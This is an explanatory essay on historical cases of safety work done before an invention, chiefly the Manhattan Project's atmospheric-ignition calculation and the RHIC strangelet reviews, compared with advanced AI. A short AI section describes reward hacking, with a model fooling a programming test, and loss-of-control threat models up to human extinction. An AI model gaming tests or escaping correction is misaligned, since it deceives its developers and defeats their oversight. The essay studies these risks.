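# Which past cases of safety work before invention resemble advanced AI?

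## What does it mean to make a technology safe before it exists?

Some AI researchers think nobody can make a technology safe before it is invented. Others reply that scientists have studied dangers in advance, and in a few cases decided how to handle them before the first nuclear bomb exploded or the first particle beams collided.

In 2023 Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, expressed scepticism about worrying over human-level AI, likening it to asking in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe (Taylor, 2023, *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*). Alan Turing had already raised the worry in 1951, before passenger jet travel began, when he said that people should expect intelligent machines to take control at some stage (quoted in AI Impacts' *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world*).

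Pre-invention safety work is research or precaution against a danger from a technology that does not yet exist, or from an experiment that nobody has yet run. A precedent is a past case of such work that people cite as a guide to AI. Advanced AI means AI that is more capable than people at most tasks that matter for gaining or keeping control, and more capable than the models available to the public in December 2026.

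Nuclear precedents are especially popular. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 scholarly works that draw on the nuclear domain for lessons about governing AI, and noted that critics often object to the resulting proposals because the two domains differ. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2022), in a history of the atomic bomb's development, suggests treating the bomb's story as another traveller's account of a nearby land rather than as a map. Such an account helps only readers who know in which respects AI and the bomb are alike.

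### The cases

Eight cases, or families of cases, fit the definition well enough to compare.

- Between 1942 and 1945, physicists on the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb, calculated whether one explosion could set the whole atmosphere alight.
- In 1999 physicists assessed whether the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, a machine in New York State that smashes atomic nuclei together, could destroy the Earth.
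- Biologists who had learned to join DNA from different organisms (recombinant DNA) paused some experiments in 1974, and met at Asilomar in California the next year to draw up safety rules.
- Other biologists have warned against making mirror life: bacteria built from mirror images of the molecules that natural organisms use.
- Engineers who design reactors and aircraft have long used small reactors, wind-tunnel models and tests of single components to judge how the full-size machine will behave.
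- The physicist Leó Szilárd patented the nuclear chain reaction in 1934, arranged for the British Admiralty to keep the patent secret, and later pressed colleagues to keep their findings on nuclear fission from Germany.
- Cryptographers began to design quantum-resistant codes long before anyone had a quantum computer large enough to break the old ones.
- Since about 2005, astronomers who search for extraterrestrial life have argued over whether messages sent into space could attract hostile listeners.

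The ratio of successes to failures in such a list would be almost meaningless, because people remember many of these episodes for their foresight or their impact. A reader made this point in a comment on a request for examples, *Can we know what to do about AI?* (Sinick, 2013), adding that systematic differences between the successes and the failures might still be interesting. The list also can't include a failure that left no one alive to record it, such as a collider destroying the Earth.

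### Earlier attempts to learn from precedents

Jonah Sinick was working for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI. Its director, Luke Muehlhauser, had asked him to make the strongest case for an objection to the institute's mission. The objection was that even if AI arrives later this century, it is hard to see how anyone could know so far ahead what to do about it. An action aimed narrowly at a distant event might have no lasting effect, miss its target or backfire. If so, effort would do more good if spent on general improvements, such as better decision-making institutions.

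The search produced little. MIRI's *How effectively can we plan for future decades?* (2013) drew no confident conclusions, and set aside both Szilárd's patent and a 1975 study of reactor safety as unlikely to help. It does give one good example of how early work could backfire. In the 1890s Svante Arrhenius worked out how the Earth's temperature depends on carbon dioxide, with an equation that scientists still use. But he greatly underestimated how fast people would burn fossil fuels, and he thought the warming would benefit humanity. Following his advice would have meant burning more coal.

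Katja Grace, a researcher at MIRI, then put the doubt into a form that historical cases could test. She talked to Alexander Berger of GiveWell, a charity evaluator, about what made AI safety efforts look unpromising to him. From that conversation Grace (2015), in *The Asilomar Conference*, took six features, and AI Impacts' *Examples of early action on risks* (2016) used the same six to look for past efforts of the same kind:

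- novelty: the event is unlike problems that people have met before;
- low scientific concern: eminent scientists are not very worried;
- complex prediction: the forecast takes more reasoning than, say, the basic physics of climate change;
- specific solution: the response is of little use if the danger never materialises;
- low feedback: people get one attempt, with few chances to see results and adjust;
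- early action: work starts fifteen years or more before the expected event.

AI safety work seemed to have the features on this list, and very few successful efforts do. This may be because people seldom attempt such work, in which case the shortage of successes is weak evidence about its chances. Or people may attempt it and fail, which would justify pessimism.

Researchers have found few close matches. The problem at Asilomar was new and complex, and feedback was hard to get safely, but Grace found that leading molecular biologists ran the effort and that the experiments they feared were already planned. AI Impacts judged Szilárd's patent a closer match, because other physicists mostly ignored the danger for at least five years and the bomb came eleven years after he filed. All four examples on the AI Impacts page concern nuclear weapons, and one is a novel by H. G. Wells.

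The six features were mainly a way to ask whether AI safety belongs to a class of efforts that are unlikely to succeed. Several describe the effort more than the danger, covering how early it began, who supported it, and what else it was good for. Two also fit AI risk less well than they did in 2015, when Grace wrote that AI researchers rarely led action on it. By late 2023, AI Impacts was citing a survey in which the median AI researcher gave a 5 to 10% chance of outcomes as bad as human extinction, depending on the wording of the question. And many of those who worry about AI in 2026 expect the danger well within fifteen years.

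### Five features of a danger

A different set of features describes the danger itself and the people who control the work, so it bears more directly on what researchers can find out and enforce. This set covers feedback through precursors, which are smaller, weaker or natural versions of a system on which people can study the risk safely. It splits complexity into two questions, one about the threat mechanism and one about the governing laws. Two of its features, the adversary and the small community, have no counterpart among the earlier six.

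| Feature | Present | Partial | Absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specified threat mechanism | Someone has set out the whole chain of steps from technology to harm, and researchers can check each step | Researchers can check some steps, while others rest on judgement | People can name the feared outcome but not the steps |
| Known governing laws | Established theory predicts how the untested system will behave, with known error | Theory covers only part of the behaviour, or nobody knows its error outside tested conditions | No established theory predicts the behaviour that matters |
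| Adversary | A known agent, human or machine, has the motive and the means to adapt and defeat the precaution | Such an agent may exist, or may be able to adapt, but the evidence is unclear | Nothing involved can adapt to the precaution |
| Small controlling community | A group small enough to agree directly can stop the work everywhere | A small group leads, but others could continue without it after a delay | Many independent groups can do the work |
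| Study on precursors | A precursor shows the same danger, and there is good reason to expect findings to survive the scale-up | A precursor exists, but nobody knows whether findings carry over | No safe version shows the danger |

Scale-up here means the step from the precursor to the larger or more capable system that is the real concern. A case's profile is its five ratings. Four of the features count in favour of early work, and the fifth, an adversary, counts against it.

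Researchers can test a warning that specifies how a disaster would happen. If they can show that one necessary step is impossible, they can rule out that route to disaster, and if every step holds, they at least know where to intervene. A vague warning allows neither, and vague predictions are common. Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* looked at old forecasts reaching ten or more years ahead and found that many were too imprecise for anyone to judge their accuracy. But even carefully checking one specific route doesn't protect against routes that nobody thought of.

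Knowing the governing laws matters most when a failed trial would kill everyone who could learn from it. No one could test atmospheric ignition by trying it, as AI Impacts points out, but the physicists understood the relevant processes well enough to calculate whether it would happen. Without such laws, people have to extrapolate from trials or rely on intuition.

Safety tests can go out of date sooner when an adversary is trying to defeat the technology. A beam weakens slowly, so a load test on it stays valid for a long time. But a lock that defeated last year's burglars may not defeat this year's, because burglars study locks. Tests against an adversary therefore cover only what it has tried so far.

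The size of the community matters because a precaution works only if everyone who could do the dangerous thing follows it. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk* found six cases somewhat similar to AI development, and lists a small field or industry among the conditions that seem to make self-governance more likely. Even in a small field, one person can undo an agreement. According to MIRI's *New report* (2015), the secrecy Szilárd campaigned for largely ended when one French physicist, Frédéric Joliot-Curie, declined to hold back a paper. Small groups also judge their own work leniently. Grace records that several of the scientists involved in Asilomar described colleagues who thought their own experiments were safe and other people's were doubtful.

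When a disaster would be too harmful to let happen, people can get feedback from its precursors instead. Grace gives the example of someone who fears that climate change will halt the ocean current that keeps Europe warm. That person can watch carbon dioxide levels to learn whether a policy is working, without waiting for the current to stop. How well this method works depends on how closely the thing people measure is linked to the disaster they fear.

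How much tests can show about the safety of an AI system has been disputed for years. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* records a 2013 discussion between Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, and several critics. Yudkowsky accepted that tests can support strong guarantees if all the trials are alike. If there are 1,001 such trials and only one fails, the failure is equally likely to be any of them, so the chance of a thousand successes followed by a failure is below one in a thousand. But he argued that ten thousand trials in simulation are not like one in the real world, and that a superintelligent system would operate under conditions its weaker versions never met. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, doubted that a robust system would make ten thousand good decisions and then suddenly make a ruinous one. He pointed to the human brain, in which hardly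 any decision depends on a single part.

### What is still uninvented about AI

Today's leading AI models are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a vast set of numbers adjusted during training. In the first stage of training, the network predicts each next word or word fragment in an enormous body of text. If it gave the correct continuation a probability *p*, the penalty is −ln *p*, which is about 0.69 if *p* was one half and about 4.6 if *p* was one in a hundred. An algorithm then shifts every number slightly in the direction that would have reduced the penalty, and repeats this across trillions of fragments.

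Developers then train the network with examples of good answers and with ratings from people or other models. They also set it tasks that a computer can score, such as writing a program that must pass a test, and reinforce whatever led to high scores. So developers choose the material and the scoring, but they don't write the resulting behaviour line by line, and nobody can yet reliably read a model's aims from its numbers.

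Training can produce misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims that its developers did not intend. The score used in training is only a proxy for what the developers want. For example, a model may pass a programming test by writing a sound program or by fooling the test, and if both earn the same score, training reinforces both. Misalignment differs from malfunction because a misaligned system may be very good at what it does. It also differs from misuse, in which a person uses a working system to cause harm.

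Misuse is one threat model, or account of how AI could cause a catastrophe. Another is loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their interests. AI Impacts describes the extreme version, in which a system far more capable than people, with goals unlike theirs, might cause human extinction while trying to acquire resources or survive.

Much of what earlier writers treated as future AI exists in December 2026. Models work as agents, planning and carrying out long tasks with software tools, and they often finish programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. They have solved famous open problems in mathematics, and they do a growing share of the research at leading AI laboratories. But no publicly known system surpasses people at most of the tasks that matter for gaining or keeping control, and there is no agreed way to calculate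 how dangerous such a system would be.

The AI that remains to be invented, then, is a scaled-up version of systems that already exist. Biologists in 1974 were in a similar position, because they had the first recombinant molecules but the epidemic organism they feared was still hypothetical. Physicists in 1942, by contrast, had no small atomic bomb to practise on. It is also hard to tell where existing AI ends and uninvented AI begins, because the leading companies have stronger models that they have not released, and because developers reach each new level of ability by improving on the last, without an event like the first atomic test to mark the date.

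Some people doubt there is any such boundary to prepare for. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* treats AI as a tool, comparable to electricity or the internet, that people can keep under control without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. If this view is right, making advanced AI safe mostly means continuing to fix existing models, and very little of the work has to come before the invention.

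## Why could physicists calculate whether a bomb would ignite the atmosphere?

The worry that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere arose in the summer of 1942, when J. Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon direct the Los Alamos laboratory, met a handful of theoretical physicists in Berkeley to discuss how a bomb might work. *The earliest DT nuclear fusion discoveries* (2023) lists eight of them, including Edward Teller, Emil Konopinski and Hans Bethe. Bethe had already worked out which nuclear reactions power the sun.

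A fission bomb gets its energy by splitting heavy nuclei. Teller was more interested in fusion, in which light nuclei join, and hoped the heat of a fission bomb would start fusion in a vessel of deuterium, or heavy hydrogen. Nitrogen nuclei can fuse too, and air is mostly nitrogen. *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* includes Horgan's 1991 interview with Bethe, who recalled that Teller came into the office one day and asked what an atomic bomb would do to the air.

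According to the laboratory's official history, *Manhattan District History* (Hawkins, Truslow and Smith, 1961), Teller's first estimate implied that a bomb would ignite the light elements in the Earth's crust. But the estimate left out radiation, which carries energy away increasingly fast as the temperature rises.

Oppenheimer took the matter to his superior, Arthur Compton, who was on holiday in Michigan. Bethe dated the trip to 1942, but Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* (2023) dates it to July 1943. Bethe said that he had meanwhile studied the problem himself and found ignition "incredibly unlikely", and that Teller and Oppenheimer were both soon persuaded. Teller later gave the problem to Konopinski at Los Alamos, and in August 1946 the two of them and Cloyd Marvin wrote up a full argument in *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*, usually known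 by its report number, LA-602.

### The condition for a spreading fire

Air would keep burning only if fusion heated it faster than it lost heat. Each fusion warms the nuclei around it, which makes further fusions more likely. But very hot air also radiates, and ordinary air is so transparent that the radiation escapes without warming the next layer. Bethe (1946) explained in a magazine article, *Can Air or Water Be Exploded?*, that the sun can burn because it is very hard for radiation to escape from it. A small fireball does not trap radiation in this way, so it loses heat more easily.

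The three physicists compared the two rates across a range of temperatures. They called the result a safety factor:

safety factor = rate of energy loss ÷ rate of energy gain from fusion

If the safety factor stays above 1 at every temperature, the air cools no matter how hot the bomb makes it. If it drops below 1 at some temperature, air that hot could in principle ignite.

Physicists state such temperatures in millions of electron volts (MeV), a unit of energy. A temperature of 1 MeV is about 11.6 billion degrees.

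### How much heat fusion could add

The report treated fusion between two nitrogen nuclei as the most dangerous reaction, since the other common nuclei in air are more stable and yield less energy. *Atmospheric Ignition* (Fotedar, Owusu-Boamah and McCrea, 2024) gives the equation, in which two nitrogen-14 nuclei turn into a magnesium-24 nucleus and an alpha particle (a helium nucleus) and release 17.7 MeV. Two nitrogen nuclei can also react in ways that release less energy, but the report assumed 17.7 MeV for every reaction.

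How often such fusions happen depends on the cross section, the target area that one nucleus presents to another. Physicists measure it in barns (one barn is 10⁻²⁴ square centimetres). In 1946 nobody had measured the cross section for nitrogen striking nitrogen. "Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" used about 2 barns, which is roughly the area within which the two nuclei touch, and so assumed that every contact ends in fusion.

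The rest is multiplication. For each nitrogen nucleus,

energy gained per second = ½ × n × ⟨σv⟩ × Q

Here n is the density of nitrogen, about 4 × 10¹⁹ nuclei per cubic centimetre, and Q is the 17.7 MeV. The term ⟨σv⟩ is the cross section multiplied by the speed at which two nuclei approach each other, averaged over all the speeds in the gas. The factor of one half appears because each fusion uses up two nuclei. With the cross section fixed, only the speed varies with temperature, and it grows as the square root of the temperature T. The gain for each nucleus is 0.42√T MeV per microsecond, with T in MeV, or about 1.3 MeV per microsecond at 10 MeV.

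A second, slightly less extreme version of the calculation reduced the cross section at low energies to account for the repulsion between nuclei. Nuclei are positively charged, and two nitrogen nuclei need about 8.6 MeV to overcome their repulsion. Nuclei with less energy can fuse only by tunneling through this barrier, a quantum effect whose probability physicists could already calculate from a theory by George Gamow.

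"Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" also considered other sources of heat. A bomb over the sea could fill the air with steam, and the hydrogen nuclei in the steam might react with nitrogen. Particles released by one fusion might also start other reactions. But the measured cross section for neutrons striking nitrogen peaked at about an eighth of a barn, and neither source could add much to a total that already assumed 2 barns.

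### How the heat would escape

At these temperatures air is a plasma, a gas of bare nuclei and loose electrons. Fusion heats the nuclei, which pass some of the heat to the electrons. The electrons give off radiation whenever a nucleus bends their path. This radiation, called bremsstrahlung ("braking radiation"), was the main energy loss in the calculation. Electrons can stay much cooler than the nuclei around them, so assuming one temperature for both would have exaggerated the loss. The physicists instead calculated the electron temperature at which the electrons gain heat from the nuclei as fast as they lose it as radiation.

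The safety factor turned out to shrink quickly as the air gets hotter. Today I Found Out's *Is It Really Possible for a Nuke to Ignite the Atmosphere?* quotes the report's summary, in which the factor falls to about 1.6 just beyond 10 MeV. Hawkins and his colleagues describe a similar calculation with a factor of 60 at 3 MeV. No bomb could make air anything like that hot:

| Temperature | What it refers to | Safety factor |
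|---|---|---|
| About 1 million degrees | Air around a 1945 bomb (Bethe) | – |
| About 20 million degrees | Centre of an ordinary star (Bethe) | – |
| About 400 million degrees | Estimated ignition point of deuterium (Hawkins and colleagues) | – |
| 3 MeV, about 35 billion degrees | Calculation in the official history | 60 |
| Just over 10 MeV, about 116 billion degrees | Lowest value in the LA-602 summary | About 1.6 |

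Even at a temperature of 10 MeV, the bomb would have to heat a great deal of air at once. The alpha particles from fusion travel about 57 metres before they stop, so a smaller hot region would lose much of its energy to the cold air outside. A ball of air with that radius contains about 4 × 10³¹ nuclei. At that temperature the nuclei have an average energy of 15 MeV each, for a total of 6 × 10³² MeV before counting the electrons. A kilogram of bomb material releases about 5 × 10²⁶ MeV if every nucleus splits. Heating the ball would therefore take more than a million kilograms, even if all the energy went into the air, and "Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" estimates that at most 1% would. Fotedar and colleagues give the weight of the first bomb's core as 6.7 kilograms.

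Bethe remembered Teller describing a reaction in which two nitrogen nuclei become carbon and oxygen. This reaction needs a much smaller ball, about 7 metres in radius, because these heavier fragments stop sooner. But it releases less energy, so the safety factor is higher.

A larger fireball would not have kept the burning going either. In Compton scattering, a particle of light and an electron collide and exchange energy. In a fireball this hot, the light usually gains energy from the electron. The bigger the fireball, the more often light collides with electrons on its way out, and the more energy it carries off. The paper predicted that this effect would stop the burning within a few hundred metres.

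### How a calculation can survive missing data

The physicists didn't know how readily nitrogen fuses, but they only needed to know that the gain was smaller than the loss. If a deliberately exaggerated gain is still smaller than a deliberately understated loss, then the true gain must be smaller than the true loss. So wherever a step in their report was uncertain, they chose the assumption that made ignition look more likely. They also left out several effects that would probably have helped keep the air from burning, because they couldn't be sure of them.

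The method can only rule ignition out. If the exaggerated gain had come out larger than the loss, physicists still wouldn't have known whether the air would burn, and someone would have had to measure the cross section. The method also requires knowing in which direction each uncertainty pushes the answer and having a believable upper limit for every unknown. Nuclear theory supplied both. In his 1946 article, Bethe considered the possibility of a resonance, an energy at which nuclei react unusually readily. He found that at the temperatures a real bomb produces, even the strongest resonance allowed by theory would leave the reaction many powers of ten too weak.

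At 10 MeV there was less room for error, because the safety factor was only 1.6. The gain is proportional to the cross section, so a true value of 4 barns instead of 2 would have cut the safety factor to 0.8. The case for safety did not depend on this factor alone, since no bomb could heat enough air to that temperature, but the small margin is probably why the authors wanted the cross section measured.

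Exaggerating the known steps gives no protection against a step that nobody has thought of. Teller's first estimate overstated the danger because it omitted an energy loss, but omitting a source of energy would have understated it. Weapon designers made that kind of mistake before the 1954 Castle Bravo test, when they overlooked a reaction in lithium. Writers on collider risk later expressed the general problem, that the argument itself may be flawed, as a formula.

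Percy Bridgman, a Nobel laureate in high-pressure physics, raised the same concern before the American bomb tests of 1946, one of which was underwater. The historian Alex Wellerstein quotes his letter on The Nuclear Secrecy Blog, in which Bridgman wrote that "even the best human intellect has not imagination enough" to foresee what might happen far into new territory. Bridgman admitted that he knew little nuclear physics, and Wellerstein thinks he worried less about the planet than about a public backlash against science if the argument that the tests were safe later looked weak.

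Konopinski, Marvin and Teller ended by allowing a "distant possibility" that the air might burn in some less simple way. They added that even a reaction that died out within a few hundred metres might do worldwide damage through shock and radioactive contamination. Because their argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis, they called further work "highly desirable".

### What physicists knew before the first test

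LA-602 is dated thirteen months after the first atomic bomb exploded in the Trinity test on 16 July 1945, so it can't show by itself what its authors knew that morning. Wellerstein has found references to a 1943 report on the subject by Konopinski and Teller but hasn't seen it, and isn't sure the earlier reasoning was exactly the same.

Hawkins's official history gives the best outline of the earlier work. It dates the calculation with the factor of 60 to the project's early period and describes the same approach, which assumed only the most energetic reaction and the largest cross sections that theory allowed. Hawkins concluded that "science and common sense" ruled out igniting the atmosphere. But he wrote in 1946 and 1947, when LA-602 already existed or was in preparation, so its numbers may have influenced his account of the early years.

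A letter from Teller to Enrico Fermi in October 1945 suggests that confidence had grown since the Trinity test. Teller wrote that there was now "not the remotest possibility" of ignition, even from a hydrogen bomb. He thought the risk had been greater at Trinity, when the conclusions rested on longer extrapolations from known facts. Wellerstein points out that Teller was promoting the hydrogen bomb and had a reason to play up the old doubts, because they made his new certainty more impressive.

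Bethe told Horgan that the thought of igniting the atmosphere never occurred to him at Trinity. He worried that the initiator, a part he had helped design, would fail. Fermi took bets on whether the air would catch fire, which Bethe remembered as a joke to relieve the tension. James Conant, one of the project's senior administrators, was less sure. The flash lasted so much longer than he expected that he briefly thought the atmosphere had caught fire.

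Physicists were confident that a bomb would not ignite the atmosphere basically because radiation removes heat faster than nitrogen fusion supplies it. They almost certainly recognized this in 1942 or soon after, but it is much less clear how carefully anyone had worked out the margin by July 1945.

### Three in a million

In 1959, the novelist Pearl Buck published an interview with Compton that gave a different account. She reported that he would have stopped the project if the calculated chance of vaporising the Earth had been above about three in one million, and that it was slightly lower. Bethe rejected this in 1976: "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible."

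Historians can't settle what Compton said. AI Impacts thinks he probably did set a limit of three in a million, because he never disputed the article, though he died only three years after it appeared. Nautilus is more doubtful about the interview, because many of Buck's quotations match Compton's 1956 memoir almost word for word. Bethe thought Buck had misunderstood him. With a world population of about 2.3 billion, a risk of three in a million amounts to an expected 7,000 deaths, even ignoring future generations. The number has also changed in retelling: Horgan gives it as one in three million, which is nine times smaller. AI researchers have since borrowed Compton's name for the "Compton constant", a proposed estimate of the chance of losing control of AI.

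The surviving calculation cannot have produced Buck's figure, because it compares two rates of energy flow and their ratio isn't a probability. If Compton had a number, it must have come from somewhere else, perhaps from a judgement about how likely the physicists were to be wrong. Bethe assumed the physics was right, whereas a limit of three in a million makes sense only as an allowance for the chance that it was wrong.

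Bethe had used milder language in the 1940s. According to Time, he told a Senate committee that ignition "seems extremely unlikely". In the 1946 article, he granted that some scientists might see a remote chance of error in the theory itself, and he wanted a new detailed check before testing any improved bomb.

### Dudley's challenge

The government declassified LA-602 in 1973. Two years later the radiation physicist H. C. Dudley revived Buck's story in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, warned of an "ultimate catastrophe", and asked for someone to repeat the calculations on a modern computer. Few colleagues accepted his physics, but the request was reasonable, and weapons scientists at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory in California redid the calculations.

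Within weeks, the laboratory's director replied in *LLL Comments on the Ultimate Catastrophe* (Batzel, 1975) that experimenters had by then measured nitrogen fusion at energies near the barrier, and that below the barrier the cross section fell off much as Gamow's theory predicts. His staff nevertheless assumed a cross section five times the geometric value and simulated a 375-megaton explosion in air. The simulated air lost heat so quickly that the reactions stopped after adding less than 2.5% to the bomb's energy, even though a cross section that large would have made gains exceed losses at 10 MeV on the simple balance of 1946. A simulated ocean of pure heavy water, in which deuterium replaces all the ordinary hydrogen, didn't sustain burning either.

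Two Livermore physicists, Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, then asked what conditions would allow a nuclear detonation to spread through a planet's atmosphere or oceans. In their 1979 paper, *Necessary conditions for the initiation and propagation of nuclear-detonation waves in plane atmospheres*, they concluded that neither the air nor the oceans of the Earth could sustain a nuclear detonation under any circumstances. In an example Wellerstein highlights, seas with twenty times as much deuterium as the real ones could ignite, but only with an explosion of 20 million megatons, compared with 50 megatons for the largest bomb ever detonated.

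This result was stronger than the one in LA-602, which in 1946 ruled out one particular route to disaster but acknowledged that there might be others. Weaver and Wood worked out what any such detonation would need to spread, so their conclusion also covered routes nobody had described.

### One mechanism and one inequality

Teller's worry was unusually easy to check because every step of the threat was specified. A bomb heats the air, nitrogen nuclei fuse, and the energy they release heats more air. Everyone agreed on these steps, and the chain fails if the air loses energy faster than it gains it. The physicists could therefore answer a vague question about the end of the world by comparing two rates. This case rates "present" for a specified mechanism, one of the five features.

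Physicists also knew the governing laws. Nobody had data on nitrogen fusion, but according to the official history, the repulsion between nuclei was among the best understood phenomena in physics. Bethe noted that experiments had always confirmed Gamow's theory for light nuclei at low energies. Physicists could therefore set an upper limit on a quantity they had never measured.

Precursors played a smaller part, and their rating is "partial". Nobody could test ignition on a small atmosphere, but stars contain the same elements at higher temperatures than the air around a bomb, and these elements do not burn explosively there. Bethe treated this only as supporting evidence, because astronomers' estimates of the temperatures inside stars were themselves based on theory.

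The physicists faced no adversary in this calculation. Germany was a rival in building the bomb, but it could not change how nitrogen behaves, and nitrogen does not change in response to a safety calculation. The case rates "partial" on having a small community, because the project's leaders could have called off their own test but not one in another country. This mattered little, because the answer was the same for anyone who built a bomb.

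## How was collider safety argued when the physics was partly unknown?

The physicists who calculated whether air would burn could set an upper limit on every quantity they hadn't measured. Collider physicists have a harder task because they build their machines to study conditions that theory doesn't fully cover.

The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven National Laboratory collides gold nuclei head-on at nearly the speed of light. In July 1999, a few months before its experiments were due to start, *Scientific American* printed a letter about black holes at Brookhaven. The physicist Frank Wilczek replied with a comment about strangelets, hypothetical particles that he compared to "ice-9", a fictional substance that would freeze an ocean on contact. Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999) write in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?* that his comment may have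 set off the public alarm. Brookhaven's director asked four physicists, including Wilczek, to review the danger.

Busza, Jaffe and colleagues (1999), in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, considered three disasters. They quickly dismissed black holes, because even on very generous assumptions the gravity in a collision would be about 10²² times too weak to form one. They also asked whether a collision could shift empty space into a state of lower energy, a change that would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything. Their evidence against this came from cosmic rays, the fast particles and nuclei that travel through space. About 10⁴⁷ cosmic-ray collisions between iron nuclei at RHIC's energy or above have already happened close enough for their effects to reach us, and space is still intact. Most of the review was about the third possible disaster, the creation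 of strangelets.

### The strangelet chain

Ordinary nuclei contain two kinds of quark, up and down. Strange matter would also contain a heavier kind, the strange quark, and a strangelet would be a small lump of strange matter. Nobody has found one, but in 1984 Edward Witten suggested that strange matter might be more stable than ordinary nuclei. If so, a nucleus that touched a strangelet could release energy by turning into strange matter.

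Busza and colleagues listed four conditions that would all have to hold before a collider could start such a reaction, and gave a reason to doubt each:

1. Strange matter is stable without outside pressure. Searches have found none, and rough calculations make its stability unlikely but can't exclude it.
2. Very small lumps last long enough to come to rest. Surface effects should make small lumps less stable than large ones.
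3. A collision can produce such a lump. Strangelets would be cold and dense, while the collisions are extremely hot, so making one would be like making an ice cube in a furnace.
4. The lump has a negative electric charge. Equal numbers of the three quarks would cancel out to zero charge, but strange quarks are heavier, so there should be slightly fewer of them, which leaves the lump positive.

The charge matters because a positive strangelet would repel nuclei and sit harmlessly where it landed, while a negative one would attract a nucleus and absorb it. It would then capture electrons until it was negative again and attract another nucleus. Dar and colleagues estimated that it would sink to the centre of the Earth once it reached about 0.3 billionths of a gram. It might eventually turn the planet into a ball about 100 metres in radius.

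The Earth is safe if any one of the four conditions fails. Busza and colleagues estimated how likely the third was to be met. In lower-energy experiments, each extra proton or neutron in a clump makes the clump about 50 times rarer, and they assumed that each strange quark makes it another 5 times rarer. A typical dangerous strangelet would need 18 more particles than the simplest two-particle nucleus, and 22 strange quarks. Multiplying these factors gives about one such strangelet in 10⁴⁶ collisions, while RHIC would produce about 2 × 10¹¹ gold collisions in ten years.

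But that estimate extrapolates from experiments at lower energies. Physicists know the equations that govern quarks, but they can't solve them reliably for something as complicated as a lump of strange matter. The reviewers therefore trusted theory only where the margin was many powers of ten. They thought the theoretical case was strong enough on its own, but they also looked for evidence in nature.

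### What the Moon and the stars can rule out

Cosmic rays include heavy nuclei, and the Moon has no atmosphere to stop them from hitting the iron in its surface. Busza and colleagues calculated that iron nuclei have struck lunar iron about 10²⁸ times in five billion years, at energies they considered more likely than RHIC's to make strangelets. If RHIC were likely to make even one dangerous strangelet, the Moon should have made about 10¹⁷ of them.

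Dar and colleagues saw a gap in the argument from cosmic rays. When a cosmic ray hits a nucleus at rest, the products move on at nearly the speed of light, and a strangelet among them would probably break up before it stopped. At RHIC the two beams have equal and opposite momentum, so a strangelet might emerge almost at rest and survive.

The Brookhaven reviewers allowed for this by assuming that only one lunar strangelet in a million would survive. That leaves the equivalent of 10²² lunar trials, none of which destroyed the Moon, so the chance of disaster per collision should be below about 10⁻²². Over RHIC's 2 × 10¹¹ collisions, the total chance is below 2 × 10⁻¹¹. This figure is an upper bound, so the true risk could be anywhere from zero to that value.

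Dar and colleagues made a harsher assumption, that all strangelets form at rest relative to the collision, so that none would survive on the Moon. They therefore considered the rare nearly head-on collisions between cosmic rays in space. Strangelets from those collisions would drift into the gas that forms stars, and would then destroy the stars in explosions resembling supernovae. If *p* is the chance of making a strangelet in one collision, an average star would contain about 10¹⁶ × *p* of them, and a galaxy with 25 billion stars would lose about 2.5 × 10¹⁶ × *p* stars a year. But astronomers see fewer than five supernovae per galaxy in a thousand years, and would have noticed if strangelets were adding another 2.5. So *p* must be below about 10⁻¹⁹, which puts the chance of RHIC making a strangelet in ten years below about 2 × 10⁻⁸.

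| Collisions that could make a dangerous strangelet | Natural evidence | Bound on disaster over ten years of RHIC |
|---|---|---|
| Iron on iron, at lower energy | Moon | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| "Gold" on iron, at lower energy | Moon | 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Iron on iron, at RHIC's energy | Moon | 10⁻⁵ |
| "Gold" on iron, at RHIC's energy | Moon | None |
| Lead or gold nuclei only, at RHIC's energy | Supernova rate | 2 × 10⁻⁸ |

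The lunar bounds come from the revised version of the review, published in 2000, in which "gold" covers all similarly heavy nuclei. These bounds weaken as the natural collisions become more like RHIC's, because very heavy and very energetic cosmic rays are rare. The supernova bound also weakens at higher collision energies. Dar and colleagues calculated that their safety margin would be about 50,000 times smaller for the lead collisions planned at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. That would raise the ten-year bound from 2 × 10⁻⁸ to about 10⁻³.

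### Kent's criticisms

Dar and colleagues called their result "a safe and stringent upper bound" and wrote that it would be safe to run RHIC for 500 million years. Adrian Kent, a physicist at Cambridge, pointed out that this doesn't follow, because a risk within their bound of 2 × 10⁻⁹ a year could add up to a high probability of destroying the Earth over 500 million years.

*A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (Kent, 2003) also quotes the first version of the Brookhaven review, which described bounds of about one in 10,000 and one in 50,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". In a note added in 2015, Kent guessed at how the reviewers had gone wrong. If the Moon should have produced *N* dangerous strangelets by now, its chance of having survived is e⁻ᴺ. On the more pessimistic assumptions in the first version, near-certain disaster at RHIC would mean an *N*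 of at least 10,000, and the Moon could not have survived. But a one-in-10,000 chance of disaster would mean an *N* of 1, giving the Moon a 37% chance of surviving. The Moon's survival is therefore excellent evidence against a near-certain disaster but very little evidence against a one-in-10,000 chance of one.

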